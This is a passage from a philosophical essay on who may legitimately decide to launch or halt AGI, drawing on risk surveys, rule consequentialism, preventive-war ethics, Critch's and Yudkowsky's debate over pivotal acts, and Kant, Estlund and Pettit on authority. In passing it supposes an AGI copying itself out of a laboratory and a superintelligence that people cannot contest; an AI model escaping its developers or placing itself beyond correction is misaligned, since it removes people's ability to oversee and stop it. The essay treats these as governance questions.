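| Half | 41% | 11% |
| All | 16% | 16% |

If the errors are half shared, the licence is still almost four times as dangerous as a vote. If they are entirely shared, the two rules are equally bad, and the laboratories need an opinion from someone who doesn't share their sources. So the objection is right about the formula, but it is a reason to bring in outsiders, not to trust the laboratory that wants to go first.

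Asking an AI system is unlikely to supply the outside opinion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a survey in which 241 language models from 33 developers answered the same question. Their answers converged on about 10%, with far less spread than human experts show. Developers train these models on much the same kind of text, so 241 similar answers may be worth little more than one. Five managers who each consulted a different model might therefore give too much weight to the models' agreement.

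### How far apart the estimates are

The model's standard deviation of 1 is invented, so we need evidence of how much informed people actually disagree. The newest large survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed them since 2016. It published this fourth round in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. They gave the probability that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 round, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers said at least 10%, and 26% said at least 25%.

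These opinions come from the roughly 10% of invited researchers who replied. People at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. The respondents also split almost evenly on which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years: 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the present one.

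In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts on the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The experts gave one estimate assuming slow AI progress until 2030 and another assuming rapid progress.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
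| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are medians, so half of the experts gave lower numbers and half gave higher ones. The 10% at the bottom of the table is for mass death by 2100, assuming rapid progress, while the 10% in the AI Impacts survey has no date and includes a loss of power in which nobody need die. The numbers are higher again in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which set a lower bar for catastrophe that could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years. A developer or an official who wants a particular number can usually find a survey that gives it.

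The choice of respondents matters as much as the choice of question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University whose median answer to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, before the event began, was in the 40% to 60% range. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so they were not a random sample, and neither are people who choose to found an AI company.

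Suppose the true probability of extinction is 5%, well above the break-even point of 1.25% in the earlier example. Somebody who puts it at 0.1% would launch, and somebody who puts it at 25% might consider sabotage. Both could be sincere, and the surveys suggest that many clever people have estimates about as far from the middle. Not all of the spread is error, since some experts may know things that others don't, but nobody can yet tell which ones.

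Calibration would normally help here. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten. We can check this for a weather forecaster within a few months, but not for forecasts of human extinction, which has never happened and would leave no one to check them. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions that do get settled. In the same wave, the median superforecaster thought it 70% likely that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, close to the experts' 62% and well above the public's 35%. We will eventually be able to score that forecast, but we would learn little from it about whether the same people can distinguish a 1% chance of extinction from a 10% chance.

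Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have not been stable. AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. Every revision moved the date earlier, so the researchers had probably been underestimating the pace. They also don't have a precise estimate in mind, because when AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation would be fully automatable, the latest answer was 2098, 56 years later for what sounds like much the same thing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

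Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and helped to invent modern AI, said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (IBTimes Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to predictions of extinction because scientific claims must be open to disproof (Scripps News, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

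Khlaaf's objection applies just as well to a developer who puts the risk at 0.1%. Neither the managers in the example nor the officials who put the risk at 10% have a record of being right about AGI launches.

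## Rules for actors who are confident in their own judgement

Before a surgeon closes a wound, a nurse counts the sponges. The surgeon must wait for the count even if she is certain that she has left none inside. She is usually right, and then the count wastes a few minutes. But surgeons who have left a sponge inside a patient are usually just as certain, so a hospital that let surgeons skip the count whenever they felt certain would lose most of the benefit of counting.

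The hospital could have this rule even if it cared only about outcomes. Similarly, someone who accepts step 5 of the argument, the reduction to expected harm, can ask which rule for AGI would do the least harm if every confident developer and government followed it. One candidate is the licence, which permits any actor that is sure of its estimates to act on them. Another requires even the most confident actor to wait for someone else's check.

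### Two ways for a consequentialist to use rules

An act consequentialist holds that an act is wrong if some available alternative would have produced more good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), no serious philosopher now recommends working out the consequences before every decision. People often don't know the consequences, and finding out can take more time and effort than the decision is worth. They also make mistakes, especially when they are in a hurry or biased in their own favour. And if everybody lied or stole whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best, nobody could trust anybody. Peter Singer and David Lewis denied that trust would break down, but the other reasons are enough for most act consequentialists to recommend simple rules, such as "don't steal", to guide decisions.

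A rule consequentialist goes further and holds that rules determine which acts are wrong. Brad Hooker developed the best-known modern version. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, quotes his formula, which selects the code of rules that would have the best expected results if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation internalized it. The effort of teaching a code counts against it, so a very complicated code is unlikely to be the best.

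Suppose a developer skips a check that a good rule requires, and its AGI turns out to be safe and cures cancer. An act consequentialist can call the decision reckless and still conclude that the launch was right, because no alternative would have done more good. Hooker would call the launch wrong. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, he warns that it can be problematic to tell people to decide by rules while denying that rules help make acts right. The disagreement matters much less to the developer's managers than to philosophers, because under both views they should wait for the check before launching.

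### What an outside check is worth

Suppose 100 actors are each sure they should do something drastic. Some want to launch an AGI, and others want to destroy one. If they act, the 70 who are right will each produce a gain of 100, and the 30 who are wrong will each produce a loss of 200.

Now suppose that every actor must submit to an outside review before acting. The reviewers stop 60% of the errors but also 20% of the good acts, and the delay lowers every actor's payoff by 10.

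| Rule | Good acts that go ahead | Errors that go ahead | Cost of delay | Average per actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 70, worth 7,000 | 30, costing 6,000 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait for the check | 56, worth 5,600 | 12, costing 2,400 | 1,000 | 22 |

The check prevents 18 errors, which would have done 3,600 in harm, and blocks 14 good acts, which would have been worth 1,400. The net benefit is 2,200, or 22 per actor, so the check is worth having as long as the delay does less than 22 in harm per actor. If the delay does more harm, perhaps because people are dying in the meantime, acting at once is the better rule.

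An actor that looks only at its own case may get a different answer. Suppose a developer believes it is 90% likely to be right. It then values acting at once at 70 and waiting for the check at only 54, so it will want to skip the check. The same is true of any actor that puts its own chance of being right above about 79%. All 100 actors are sure of themselves, so presumably they all skip the check, including the 30 who are wrong. A rule that exempts actors who consider themselves reliable therefore exempts everyone, and the average falls back to 10.

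A rule could instead exempt actors whom others have good reason to consider reliable, just as insurers charge careful drivers less. But this requires a track record of launching AGI, which nobody has.

Some checks are worse than none. Reviewers who stopped 40% of the good acts and 40% of the errors would be doing no better than chance, and they would reduce the average to 6 before accounting for the delay and to −4 after. People who complain about regulators often have this kind of review in mind, and they are sometimes right.

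The numbers are invented, and a mistaken launch of AGI might do far more harm than a successful one does good. If each error counted as a loss of 1,000, acting at once would be worth −230 on average and waiting for the check −74, so it would be better if nobody acted until either the actors or the reviewers improved. The reviewers may also have read the same papers as the developer or hope to work for it, in which case they will catch fewer of its errors. Because the example treats the actors separately, it leaves out the unilateralist's curse, under which one mistaken actor among many is enough to cause a harmful launch. It also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Its least realistic assumption is probably that people plan and prepare in the same way whichever rule is in force.

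### Preventive war

Governments have long argued over a similar rule about preventive war, which means attacking a country that is neither attacking nor about to attack, but might do so later. Its defenders usually say that war is coming anyway and will be easier to win now. The 2003 US invasion of Iraq revived the argument, because the US government justified the invasion mainly by citing weapons that Iraq turned out not to have.

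In 2004 Richard Posner, an American judge, made a consequentialist case for pre-emptive war, using an invented numerical example. The economist John Quiggin replied in *Consequentialism for beginners* (2004). He broadly agreed that consequences decide whether a war is justified, but asked whether we should judge each war separately or judge a general rule against such wars. Readers objected that a government that holds back is just as ignorant of the consequences as one that attacks. Quiggin answered in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (2004) that this symmetry is only apparent. His case for a rule relied partly on people's tendency to overestimate their own capabilities, and this mistake seems more likely to start a war than to prevent one, because a government that overrates its army expects to win quickly.

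In *Preventive War* (2004), the philosopher David Luban examines what such a rule would do. He imagines states replacing the United Nations rules on force with a doctrine that lets any state strike first at an emerging threat if fighting now is better than waiting. He thinks this would permit far too many wars. Even Henry Kissinger, who often supported the use of force, had warned that such a doctrine would give India and Pakistan each a right to attack the other. Luban adds that during the Cold War either superpower could have claimed the same right whenever it had a temporary military advantage.

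The doctrine would also permit war in the cases where people's judgement is worst. Reasonable people disagree about distant threats, and few people think rationally when the stakes are high. A country's leaders may not know what they will want in a few years, and their enemies are even less likely to know. After a preventive war, nobody finds out whether the threat was real.

Worse, the doctrine creates some of the threats that it permits states to remove. If my neighbour may attack me whenever he becomes pessimistic enough about my intentions, he is a threat to me. The doctrine then permits me to attack him, which makes me a threat to him. Luban borrows an image from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man shoots his rival in self-defence to stop the rival from shooting him in self-defence. Governments can also lie about threats, and Luban thinks American leaders did so over Iraq.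 But he gives this objection less weight because his others apply even when every government is honest.

The developer and the government in the invented example could easily end up like Schelling's two men. If officials may seize any data centre whose AGI they fear, developers have a reason to hide their progress and launch early. A hurried, secret launch is more dangerous than the one the officials feared. If developers may sabotage anyone who plans to stop them, the officials have a reason to send the soldiers sooner.

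A critic can object that even if a permissive rule led to more wars, it might reduce the total violence if waiting leads to a bigger war later. Dipert (2006) claims that game-theory simulations refute the familiar prediction that wars would become more frequent if every country were free to fight preventively. In *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, Eric Posner and Sykes (2005) model how governments decide whether to attack a "rogue" state, and conclude that a right of self-defence that also covers pre-emptive attacks could sometimes be justified. Their work is a reason not to treat Luban's prediction as certain. But a model's results depend on the motives and pay-offs its designers put into it, and Luban concedes that nobody can run the real experiment. He relies on history instead, and points out that the states that treated aggressive war as an ordinary tool of policy killed tens of millions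 of people in the twentieth century.

Luban allows one narrow exception, under which the likely victim of a rogue state may strike first but third parties may not. He defines a rogue state as one with a violent ideology, a record of acting on it and a growing arsenal, such as Germany in the mid-1930s. He also rejects the idea that a small yearly risk can add up to an emergency. If an attack has a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within *N* years is 1 − 0.9^*N*, which passes 80% after little more than 15 years. Luban thinks calling such an attack imminent would stretch the word beyond recognition, because a yearly chance of only 10% suggests that the enemy doesn't intend to attack.

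Luban's exception doesn't fit AGI well. Everybody on Earth is a likely victim of an unsafe AGI, so limiting the right to likely victims would exclude nobody. Most developers also intend no harm, which makes them more like a polluting state than like Hitler's Germany. Luban objects that a broader doctrine would make heavy emitters of greenhouse gases legitimate targets, though a polluter that might kill everyone within a decade would be a harder case.

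In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and Keohane (2004) would permit some preventive wars, but only if they are reviewed both before and after. A state that wants to strike must make a contract with a diverse group of other states, present its evidence to the UN Security Council, and agree in advance that an impartial body will judge its action later. The attacker faces sanctions if that body finds the attack unjustified, and the states that opposed the attack face them if it finds the attack justified. Because a powerful state might refuse to pay the compensation it promised, Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it deposit the assets beforehand, as the United States and Iran did when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. If the Security Council blocks the attack, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would hold its own reviews before and after. This last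 provision looks like a weakness, because a state that fails to persuade the Security Council can try a friendlier body.

The penalties should discourage states that are bluffing. They do less to discourage a government that is sincere and wrong, because it expects the later review to vindicate it. Only the earlier review can stop such a government. The earlier review matters even more for a developer, because after the launch of a lethal AGI there would be no impartial body to review the decision and nobody to receive the deposit. Reviewing a ban afterwards would also be difficult, because nobody would know whether the banned AGI would have been safe.

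### The damage done by planning

Critch made a related argument about AI laboratories in 2022, which he restated in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He thinks a laboratory does damage merely by intending to shut down all its rivals. The rivals fear it will destroy the world by mistake, so they hurry to carry out pivotal acts of their own first. To carry out this plan, the laboratory also needs staff willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders for the greater good, and such people may turn the same reasoning on their employer. Critch imagines a chief executive wondering whether one of them will slip out with a thumb drive and deploy an AGI against the company. These harms can occur even if the laboratory never shuts anyone down, so a calculation that begins with the act itself will miss them.

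One reader replied that Critch had listed the drawbacks of one option without comparing it with any other. The reader thought that aiming for a lone act would lower the chance of extinction more than aiming for joint action by governments, because a lone act was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even allowing for the reactions of rivals. The reader added that governments hadn't even banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, although everyone knows what a plague looks like and nobody makes a fortune from the research. Critch answered that the reader was still neglecting the consequences of intending to act alone.

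The reader is right that a consequentialist has to compare options. If every cooperative plan were certain to fail, a plan that terrified the other laboratories might still be the least bad one. But nobody can check the claim about orders of magnitude, and another commenter doubted that acting alone was easier at all. If a laboratory melted the world's GPUs, every government would treat it as an enemy and rebuild the chip factories. To stop them, the laboratory would have to defeat the world's armies or become a world government, which might be no easier than persuading the existing governments. Governments have also become more active since 2022, as the Sanders bill and the American order about Anthropic's models show, though the bill is still in committee and far from becoming a ban.

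The commenters also argued about an analogy to a harmless virus engineered to make people immune to all other viruses. A defender of pivotal acts thought that if the virus worked as advertised, one should obviously release it without waiting for official approval, which would take at least a decade while many people died of viral diseases. The delay would indeed be terrible, but assuming that the virus works as advertised rules out the errors that a check is meant to catch. In the numerical example, this amounts to assuming that all 100 actors are right, in which case any check is a waste of time.

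Another commenter proposed a compromise in which nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but a good person who happens to gain the ability should use it. Good people would then not need to race one another, because each would be happy for any of the others to go first. Unfortunately, the rule depends on the actor being a good person, and nearly everyone believes they are one.

Yudkowsky had given a reason to distrust that belief long before he talked about burning GPUs. In a 2008 essay on whether the end justifies the means, he argued that evolution has made people unreliable judges of their own claims to power. Among our ancestors, those who gained power tended to leave more descendants. A man might sincerely believe that the tribe would be better off without its corrupt chief, replace him, and then behave as the old chief did. So someone who finds a convincing argument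 for seizing power for everyone's good should distrust it because of its conclusion. Yudkowsky remained a consequentialist. He thought people need such a rule because their minds aren't perfectly reliable, though a perfectly reliable mind might not need it.

We can see that revolutionaries often disappoint without relying on the evolutionary story, which is hard to test. The advice counts heavily against a pivotal act that would leave one laboratory in control of a technology it had denied to everyone else. It also counts against a launch that would make the managers rich and powerful, and against a government that wants to capture an AGI rather than switch it off. A laboratory that halts its own work gives up power, so this suspicion doesn't apply to it, though its managers may be mistaken for other reasons.

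Yudkowsky also made the example of burning GPUs famous, which may seem odd. In the comments under Critch's essay, he explained that he chose it to be frank about how scary such plans are, since vague plans only sound safer. Agreeing that such plans should be described frankly does not give anyone permission to carry them out.

### Rule worship and collapse

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused rule consequentialists of "rule worship". He saw no sense in following a rule whose only purpose is to produce good outcomes when you know that breaking it would do more good.

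This objection depends mostly on the word "know". A surgeon who wants to skip the sponge count doesn't know that she has left nothing inside the patient, even if she feels certain. If an X-ray shows no sponges in the patient's abdomen, the hospital can reasonably let her close the wound, because other people can check the X-ray. The managers and officials in the AGI example have only their own estimates of *p*, the probability that building AGI kills everyone.

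A good rule will still sometimes lead people to do the worse thing. Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, considers an official with the best character by consequentialist standards. Because of that character, he may be unable to bring himself to cause an innocent person's death, even in the rare case where this would be best overall. We could train officials to make exceptions in such cases, but they would probably make them in many others too.

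David Lyons argued in the 1960s that rule consequentialism collapses into case-by-case judgement. If a rule forbids launching an AGI without an outside check, but skipping the check would do more good in some case, then adding an exception for that case would give the rule better consequences. If we add every such exception, we eventually get the rule "skip the check whenever skipping it would do more good", which permits exactly what an act consequentialist would permit.

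This argument works if people always apply the final rule correctly. Hooker avoids it by asking what would happen if people accepted a rule, including the mistakes they would then make. In practice, a developer that tries to follow Lyons's final rule will skip the check whenever it believes that skipping would do more good. The rule then has the same effect as the licence, and the average in the example drops from 22 to 10. The exceptions most likely to pass Hooker's test are short, easy to teach and hard to misapply, such as one for the surgeon's X-ray.

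### The exception for disasters

Hooker's own code has a large exception. It lets people break ordinary rules when necessary to prevent a disaster, because otherwise it would forbid a lie that could save a city. Every actor in the AGI dispute can appeal to this exception. The managers expect 100 million deaths if they stop, and the officials expect 800 million if the managers don't. If the exception covers both, Hooker's code again allows actors who are confident in their own judgement to break the rules.

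In Woollard's view, an outcome counts as a disaster only if the best code would permit people to break the particular rule at stake, in that context, to avoid it. She discusses a case from Leonard Kahn in which a demon will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should obviously lie. Kahn then reduces the number of victims one at a time, and thinks that the theory draws a sharp line somewhere. Woollard doubts this, because people couldn't learn a code with an exact number for every rule and situation. She also agrees with Hooker that how bad an outcome must be to count as a disaster depends on the rule. Saving one life is enough to justify breaking a promise, but not to justify cutting off somebody's legs.

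So the managers can't rely on the size of their number alone. They also have to consider what would happen if nearly everyone in their position accepted the same exception. If the exception covers anyone who foresees a disaster, it covers every actor in the dispute, and the rule about outside checks no longer restrains anybody.

An exception for disasters that other people can also see would be safer. Suppose an AGI is copying itself out of a laboratory, and the whole night shift hears the alarms. Under this exception, an engineer may cut the power without waiting for an outside review. She does little damage, her colleagues can confirm what she saw, and the company can restore the power if she was wrong.

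Woollard thinks Hooker's theory is more plausible because it leaves some cases vague. Vagueness is less desirable when the people applying the exception control soldiers or an AGI, because each side will settle borderline cases in its own favour. A written rule may therefore need a sharper line than morality has, as a speed limit does.

Under this approach, an honest actor might one day be right about a disaster that no outsider can see, obey the rule, and watch the disaster happen. With sponges or promises, a rule consequentialist can answer that the rule does more good than harm over many cases. Extinction can happen only once, so she has to argue instead that, before anyone knows which of the confident actors are right, a rule with a good enough check gives everybody better odds.

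### When others ignore the rule

A developer that waits for a check may lose the race to one that doesn't. Suppose a reckless rival's launch would cause a loss of 100, and the rival has a probability *r* of launching during the review. The expected loss from the delay is then 10 + 100*r* rather than 10. In the earlier example, the check was worthwhile only if this loss was below 22, so the careful developer does better to skip it once *r* is above 12%, which it could believe without assuming the worst about its rivals.

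But every developer can reason this way about the others. If five developers each see a 15% chance that a rival will overtake them, all five skip the check, and each confirms the others' fears by doing so. A rule that exempted everyone who fears a rival would restrain nobody, but a rule with no such exemption could let the least scrupulous developer reach AGI first.

Luban and Hooker both try to design rules for a world in which some people disobey. Luban tests a rule by asking what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. He notes that if all states always followed the rules, the right rule about starting wars would probably be pacifism. Hooker likewise assumes that the overwhelming majority, but not everyone, accepts the rules. Both therefore need further rules for dealing with violators. The UN Charter, for example, forbids states to attack one another but permits them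 to defend themselves.

With AGI, it may not be enough for most actors to obey the rules. If one state in fifty starts a war, the other forty-nine will usually survive, but if one developer in fifty launches an AGI recklessly, everyone might die. Somebody may therefore have to prevent violations rather than punish them later, which probably means threatening developers with force.

A rule that requires outside review would still let the officials send their soldiers, but they would do so because the developer had refused the review, which its rivals and foreign governments could confirm. Under the licence, they would send them because their own estimate of *p* was high. Luban makes a similar distinction when he treats an imminent attack as an unmistakable signal, unlike the arms programmes and alliances that states pursue all the time. A developer could still hide a training run, and inspectors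 could accuse an innocent developer, so some private judgement would remain.

When nobody enforces a rule, a careful developer can promise to submit to review as long as its main rivals do the same. It can publish in advance what evidence would release it from the promise. This gives rivals less to fear than a secret plan would. Faster reviews would also help, since a rival can do less during a two-week review than a year-long one. But a developer that never agreed to review can still question the reviewers' authority over it.

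## Legitimate authority when people disagree

A developer can question its reviewers' authority, but its critics can equally ask what gives the developer any authority to decide for them.

Suppose the managers in the invented example are right about the 0.1% risk, the launch goes well, and millions of sick people recover. A review would have caught no error and prevented no harm, so if the managers still did something wrong, it must be in how they decided. Several political philosophers think a decision can be wrong in this way, for reasons that don't depend on unanimous consent or good results.

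In *On Estlund's democratic authority*, Enoch distinguishes legitimacy from authority. A state is legitimate if it may issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. It has authority if its commands can create duties. For example, when a state with authority sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers have a new duty to stay within it.

### Being right and being in charge

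A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's knowledge. The philosopher David Estlund points out that politics is different because most people have never consented to their government. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) rejects expertise as a substitute for consent. He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

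Estlund imagines that one religion is true and that its followers therefore know best how everyone should live. If those who know best should rule, these believers should rule everyone else, including people who honestly doubt the religion. Hardly anyone would agree to be governed on those terms by a faith they reject. Estlund concludes that a claim to rule must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He excludes crazy and vicious views, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, but a mistaken view can still be qualified.

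The managers' claim to know the risk fails this test even if their figure is correct. Half the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave far higher figures, and they are neither crazy nor vicious. The officials' claim fails too, because many reasonable people think 10% is far too high.

Fairness alone doesn't seem to be enough, because tossing a coin is perfectly fair and nobody wants to choose a government that way. Estlund thinks we reject the coin toss because we expect voters to have some intelligence, so that a vote does better than chance. He therefore wants a procedure that tends to find the right answer and is acceptable to all qualified points of view. Another procedure might be more accurate, but it has no authority if reasonable people can't accept it.

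His model is a jury trial, which, if properly conducted, creates duties even when the verdict is wrong. Within limits, a jailer mustn't free a prisoner he believes is innocent, and neighbours mustn't punish a man the jury acquitted. If juries decided at random, nobody would have much reason to respect their verdicts. A developer that defies a legislature's ban because it knows the launch is safe resembles a jailer who frees a prisoner he knows is innocent, and being right doesn't excuse the jailer.

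A critic can doubt that a legislature would make better decisions about AGI than a coin flip. Voters know little about AI, and many legislators know little more. Estlund observes that parents do badly in quizzes about raising children, yet many of them raise children well. But parents see the results of their decisions every day, and no legislature has seen the results of an AGI launch. A legislature does have some of the features that Estlund thinks make juries accurate, because it can hear evidence from both sides and question witnesses. A minister who decides by decree after talking to one adviser has fewer of these features.

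The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends voting for a different reason. According to Latham-Gambi's *The Circumstances of Politics*, Waldron thinks politics arises when people feel the need for a common decision but disagree about what it should be. Friends who disagree about which film to see can go to different cinemas, but people who disagree about AGI can't each have their own outcome, so one side will have to accept the other's choice, even if it kills them. Waldron favours majority decisions in such cases because they give equal weight to each person's view. This makes voting "a way of respecting persons" (Waldron, quoted in Eisgruber's *Democracy and Disagreement*, 2002) as well as a useful device for getting something done.

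On this view, managers who launch without asking anyone and officials who impose a ban by decree both give no weight to other people's judgement of the risk. A developer that loses a vote is also overruled, but its staff's judgement counted as much as anyone else's.

Estlund objects that if reasonable people disagree about nearly everything important in politics, they will disagree about majority rule too. Waldron wants political authority to be justifiable to each person, and if that means nobody can reasonably object to it, no procedure will qualify and the result is anarchism. Estlund suggests avoiding this by holding that a procedure can be justifiable to someone who still has a reasonable objection to it. This is plausible enough, since a chess player can have good reasons to prefer different tournament rules and still have no good reason to ignore the result.

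Latham-Gambi also has a worry that matters more for AGI, which is that too much attention to disagreement hides how fragile shared political life is. People disagree widely about AGI, but it isn't clear that they all feel the need for a common decision. A laboratory that expects to win the race may be content without one. Waldron explains how people who want to decide together can do so fairly, but for a reason why they must, we have to go back to work from two centuries earlier.

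### Kant and the duty to decide together

Immanuel Kant wondered how one person's choice could create a duty for another. If a woman fences off a field that nobody owns, everyone else is supposed to keep out, even while she is away, though they had no part in her decision. Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, explains why the obvious answers don't satisfy Kant, who held that "a unilateral will is not a law for anyone else". Her claim can't depend on everyone's consent, because then nobody could use anything without permission from everyone else. Nor is it enough that private property benefits everyone in the long run, because people aren't entitled to force you into an arrangement just because it benefits you.

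Kant's solution is a public authority that acts for everybody. If the law gives every person the same power to acquire land, the woman with the fence is using a power that came from everyone, including the people she excludes. Ripstein calls such authorization "omnilateral", meaning it comes from everyone's will together. The people express this will through institutions, so Kant doesn't need to show that they ever signed an agreement.

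Property also needs enforcement. Suppose everybody knows who owns what, but there are no police or courts. If I leave your goods alone without assurance that you will leave mine alone, what I keep depends on your goodwill, and Kant thinks I have no duty to accept that. Laboratories make a similar complaint when they say they can't halt unless their rivals do.

The remaining problem is how to apply the rules. Two honest neighbours may disagree about where a boundary runs, and neither has to accept the other's opinion. A court can end the dispute because it has the authority to decide for both, even if it is mistaken about the boundary. Kant therefore wants a legislature to make the law, an executive to enforce it and a judiciary to apply it.

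Other philosophers had argued that people need government because they are selfish or badly informed. Kant thought his three problems would remain "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be". His argument therefore differs from the unilateralist's curse, which would disappear if nobody made mistakes. On his view, five laboratories with perfect judgement would still have no right to settle the matter for everyone else.

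Kant and the six-step argument both start from a situation in which each actor follows its own judgement and nobody has agreed to anyone else's. The defender of step 5 concludes that only expected harms are left to compare. Kant concludes that people who can't avoid one another have a duty to leave that situation. He says that those who choose to stay in it do no wrong to each other by feuding, since none of them has enforceable rights to lose, but that they do wrong "in the highest degree" by staying. If every option for AGI really is unilateral, then the first duty is to create a common way of deciding. Whoever decides can then consider the comparison of harms as evidence.

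In a boundary dispute, Kant allows a man to force his neighbour to join him under a common law and accept a judge, but not to force the neighbour to accept the man's own view of the boundary. The licence, by contrast, permits an actor to force its preferred outcome on everyone.

If the managers and officials in the example live in the same country, they already have a legislature and courts, and the managers should accept what these decide. So should the officials, because Kant insists that an executive acting without a law behind it is only a group of people acting on their own. Soldiers who close a data centre merely because a minister believes the risk is 10% therefore act as unilaterally as the managers would by launching. An American president couldn't cite the Sanders bill as authority for such a raid unless Congress passed it.

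The developer may object that it claims no authority over anyone and is only running computers in its own building. Ripstein accepts that people constantly change one another's situation without needing public permission. A collector may buy the rare stamp that others were saving up for, and someone may lead a children's nature walk along a path where others hoped for solitude. These acts disappoint people but do not impose a new duty on them.

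Unlike the nature walk, launching AGI might kill everyone. Kant holds that people have a right over their own bodies that no institution has to create, and that they may repel anyone who violates it. The developer also asks more of other people than it admits. It expects them to stay out of its building, and their duty to do so depends on property law. It can hardly use the law to keep soldiers out and then deny that the law may set conditions on what happens inside. These conditions have limits, since Ripstein thinks no public authority could abolish private acquisition altogether, but requiring a review before a dangerous launch falls far short of that.

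The argument is less secure between countries. Kant's case for a compulsory state rests on property, and Ripstein says it can't be derived directly from people's right over their own bodies. A farmer in Malawi and a laboratory in California have no boundary in dispute. Extending Kant's duty to them requires assuming that a shared mortal danger can justify the duty in place of property, which seems reasonable, but Kant didn't prove it.

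A more serious problem is that, before a common judge exists, Kant permits someone who faces apparent aggression to defend himself as he thinks right. Two people may each honestly believe the other is the attacker, and nobody has the authority to say which is correct. Kant extended this right to nations, even against attacks they only anticipate. A foreign government that honestly believed a laboratory was about to kill its citizens could invoke this right to bomb the laboratory. That is uncomfortably close to the licence, and Luban's objections to preventive war apply to it.

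The right is narrower than the licence in one way, because it is purely protective. It might cover a government that tries to stop a lethal launch, but not a developer that launches to cure people. However, a developer could claim to be defending itself by disabling a rival's AGI, so the right would still permit some pivotal acts.

### Power that nobody can check

A slave with a kind master may go for years without a beating or even an order, but he still isn't free, because the master could change his mind at any time. Philip Pettit builds a theory of freedom on cases like this, as part of philosophy's republican tradition (unrelated to the American party). As Rost (2026) summarises it in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, freedom means that no one can interfere with you arbitrarily, not just that no one does. Pettit calls this non-domination. The state can coerce people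 without dominating them, but only if they have "equally shared control" over those in power.

On this theory, a laboratory already dominates everyone if it could launch a dangerous AGI tomorrow and nobody else could stop it, even if it never launches. A voluntary halt doesn't solve the problem, because the laboratory could start again next month. Having careful managers doesn't solve it either.

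A national ban is more legitimate at home, where citizens can challenge it in court and vote out the politicians who passed it, but foreign patients who wanted the cure can do neither. A government that banned private development and secretly continued its own would be less legitimate than either, because it would hold the same power with fewer rivals to limit it.

Rost is mainly interested in what happens if AI succeeds. He considers a superintelligence that governs within set bounds, and argues that even a perfectly benevolent one would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions. People can only contest a decision if they can tell that something is wrong with it, and they may not be able to if the governor is permanently far more intelligent than they are. Rost thinks better institutions can't fix this and that philosophers would need a new theory. But an AGI need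 not govern anyone, and people who can understand a system's work and switch it off still have some control over it.

One may object that the capacity to harm is everywhere, since any strong stranger on a railway platform could push me under a train. A republican can answer that the stranger isn't dominating me as long as the law restrains him. But the law restrains him mostly by threatening punishment afterwards, and with AGI that would be too late for the same reason that a review after the launch would be too late.

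The theory also creates a problem for people who want a world body to police AGI, because a body strong enough to stop every laboratory would be a new source of domination unless people everywhere could control it. Pettit favours dividing power among separate branches, partly because this makes arbitrary power harder to organize. That has worked tolerably well in some countries, but nobody has tried it with a body answerable to eight billion people.

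### Raz and the case for expert rule

The opposing view is that authority exists to get things right. Estlund himself describes its appeal: if some people know what we ought to do together, that is a strong reason to give them the power to make sure we do it. The economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people around too, and that a panel of economists that blocks a tariff mainly prevents the majority from bossing consumers. Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) adds that an accurate "because I know best" seems a much better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund conceded that a ruling majority does boss people and that some bosses are legitimate. He denied only that knowing best is enough to make someone a legitimate boss.

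Caplan's point is persuasive here. Suppose 60% of the world votes to launch an AGI with a 40% risk of extinction because they want to live for a thousand years. The other 40% could reasonably want an expert panel with a veto.

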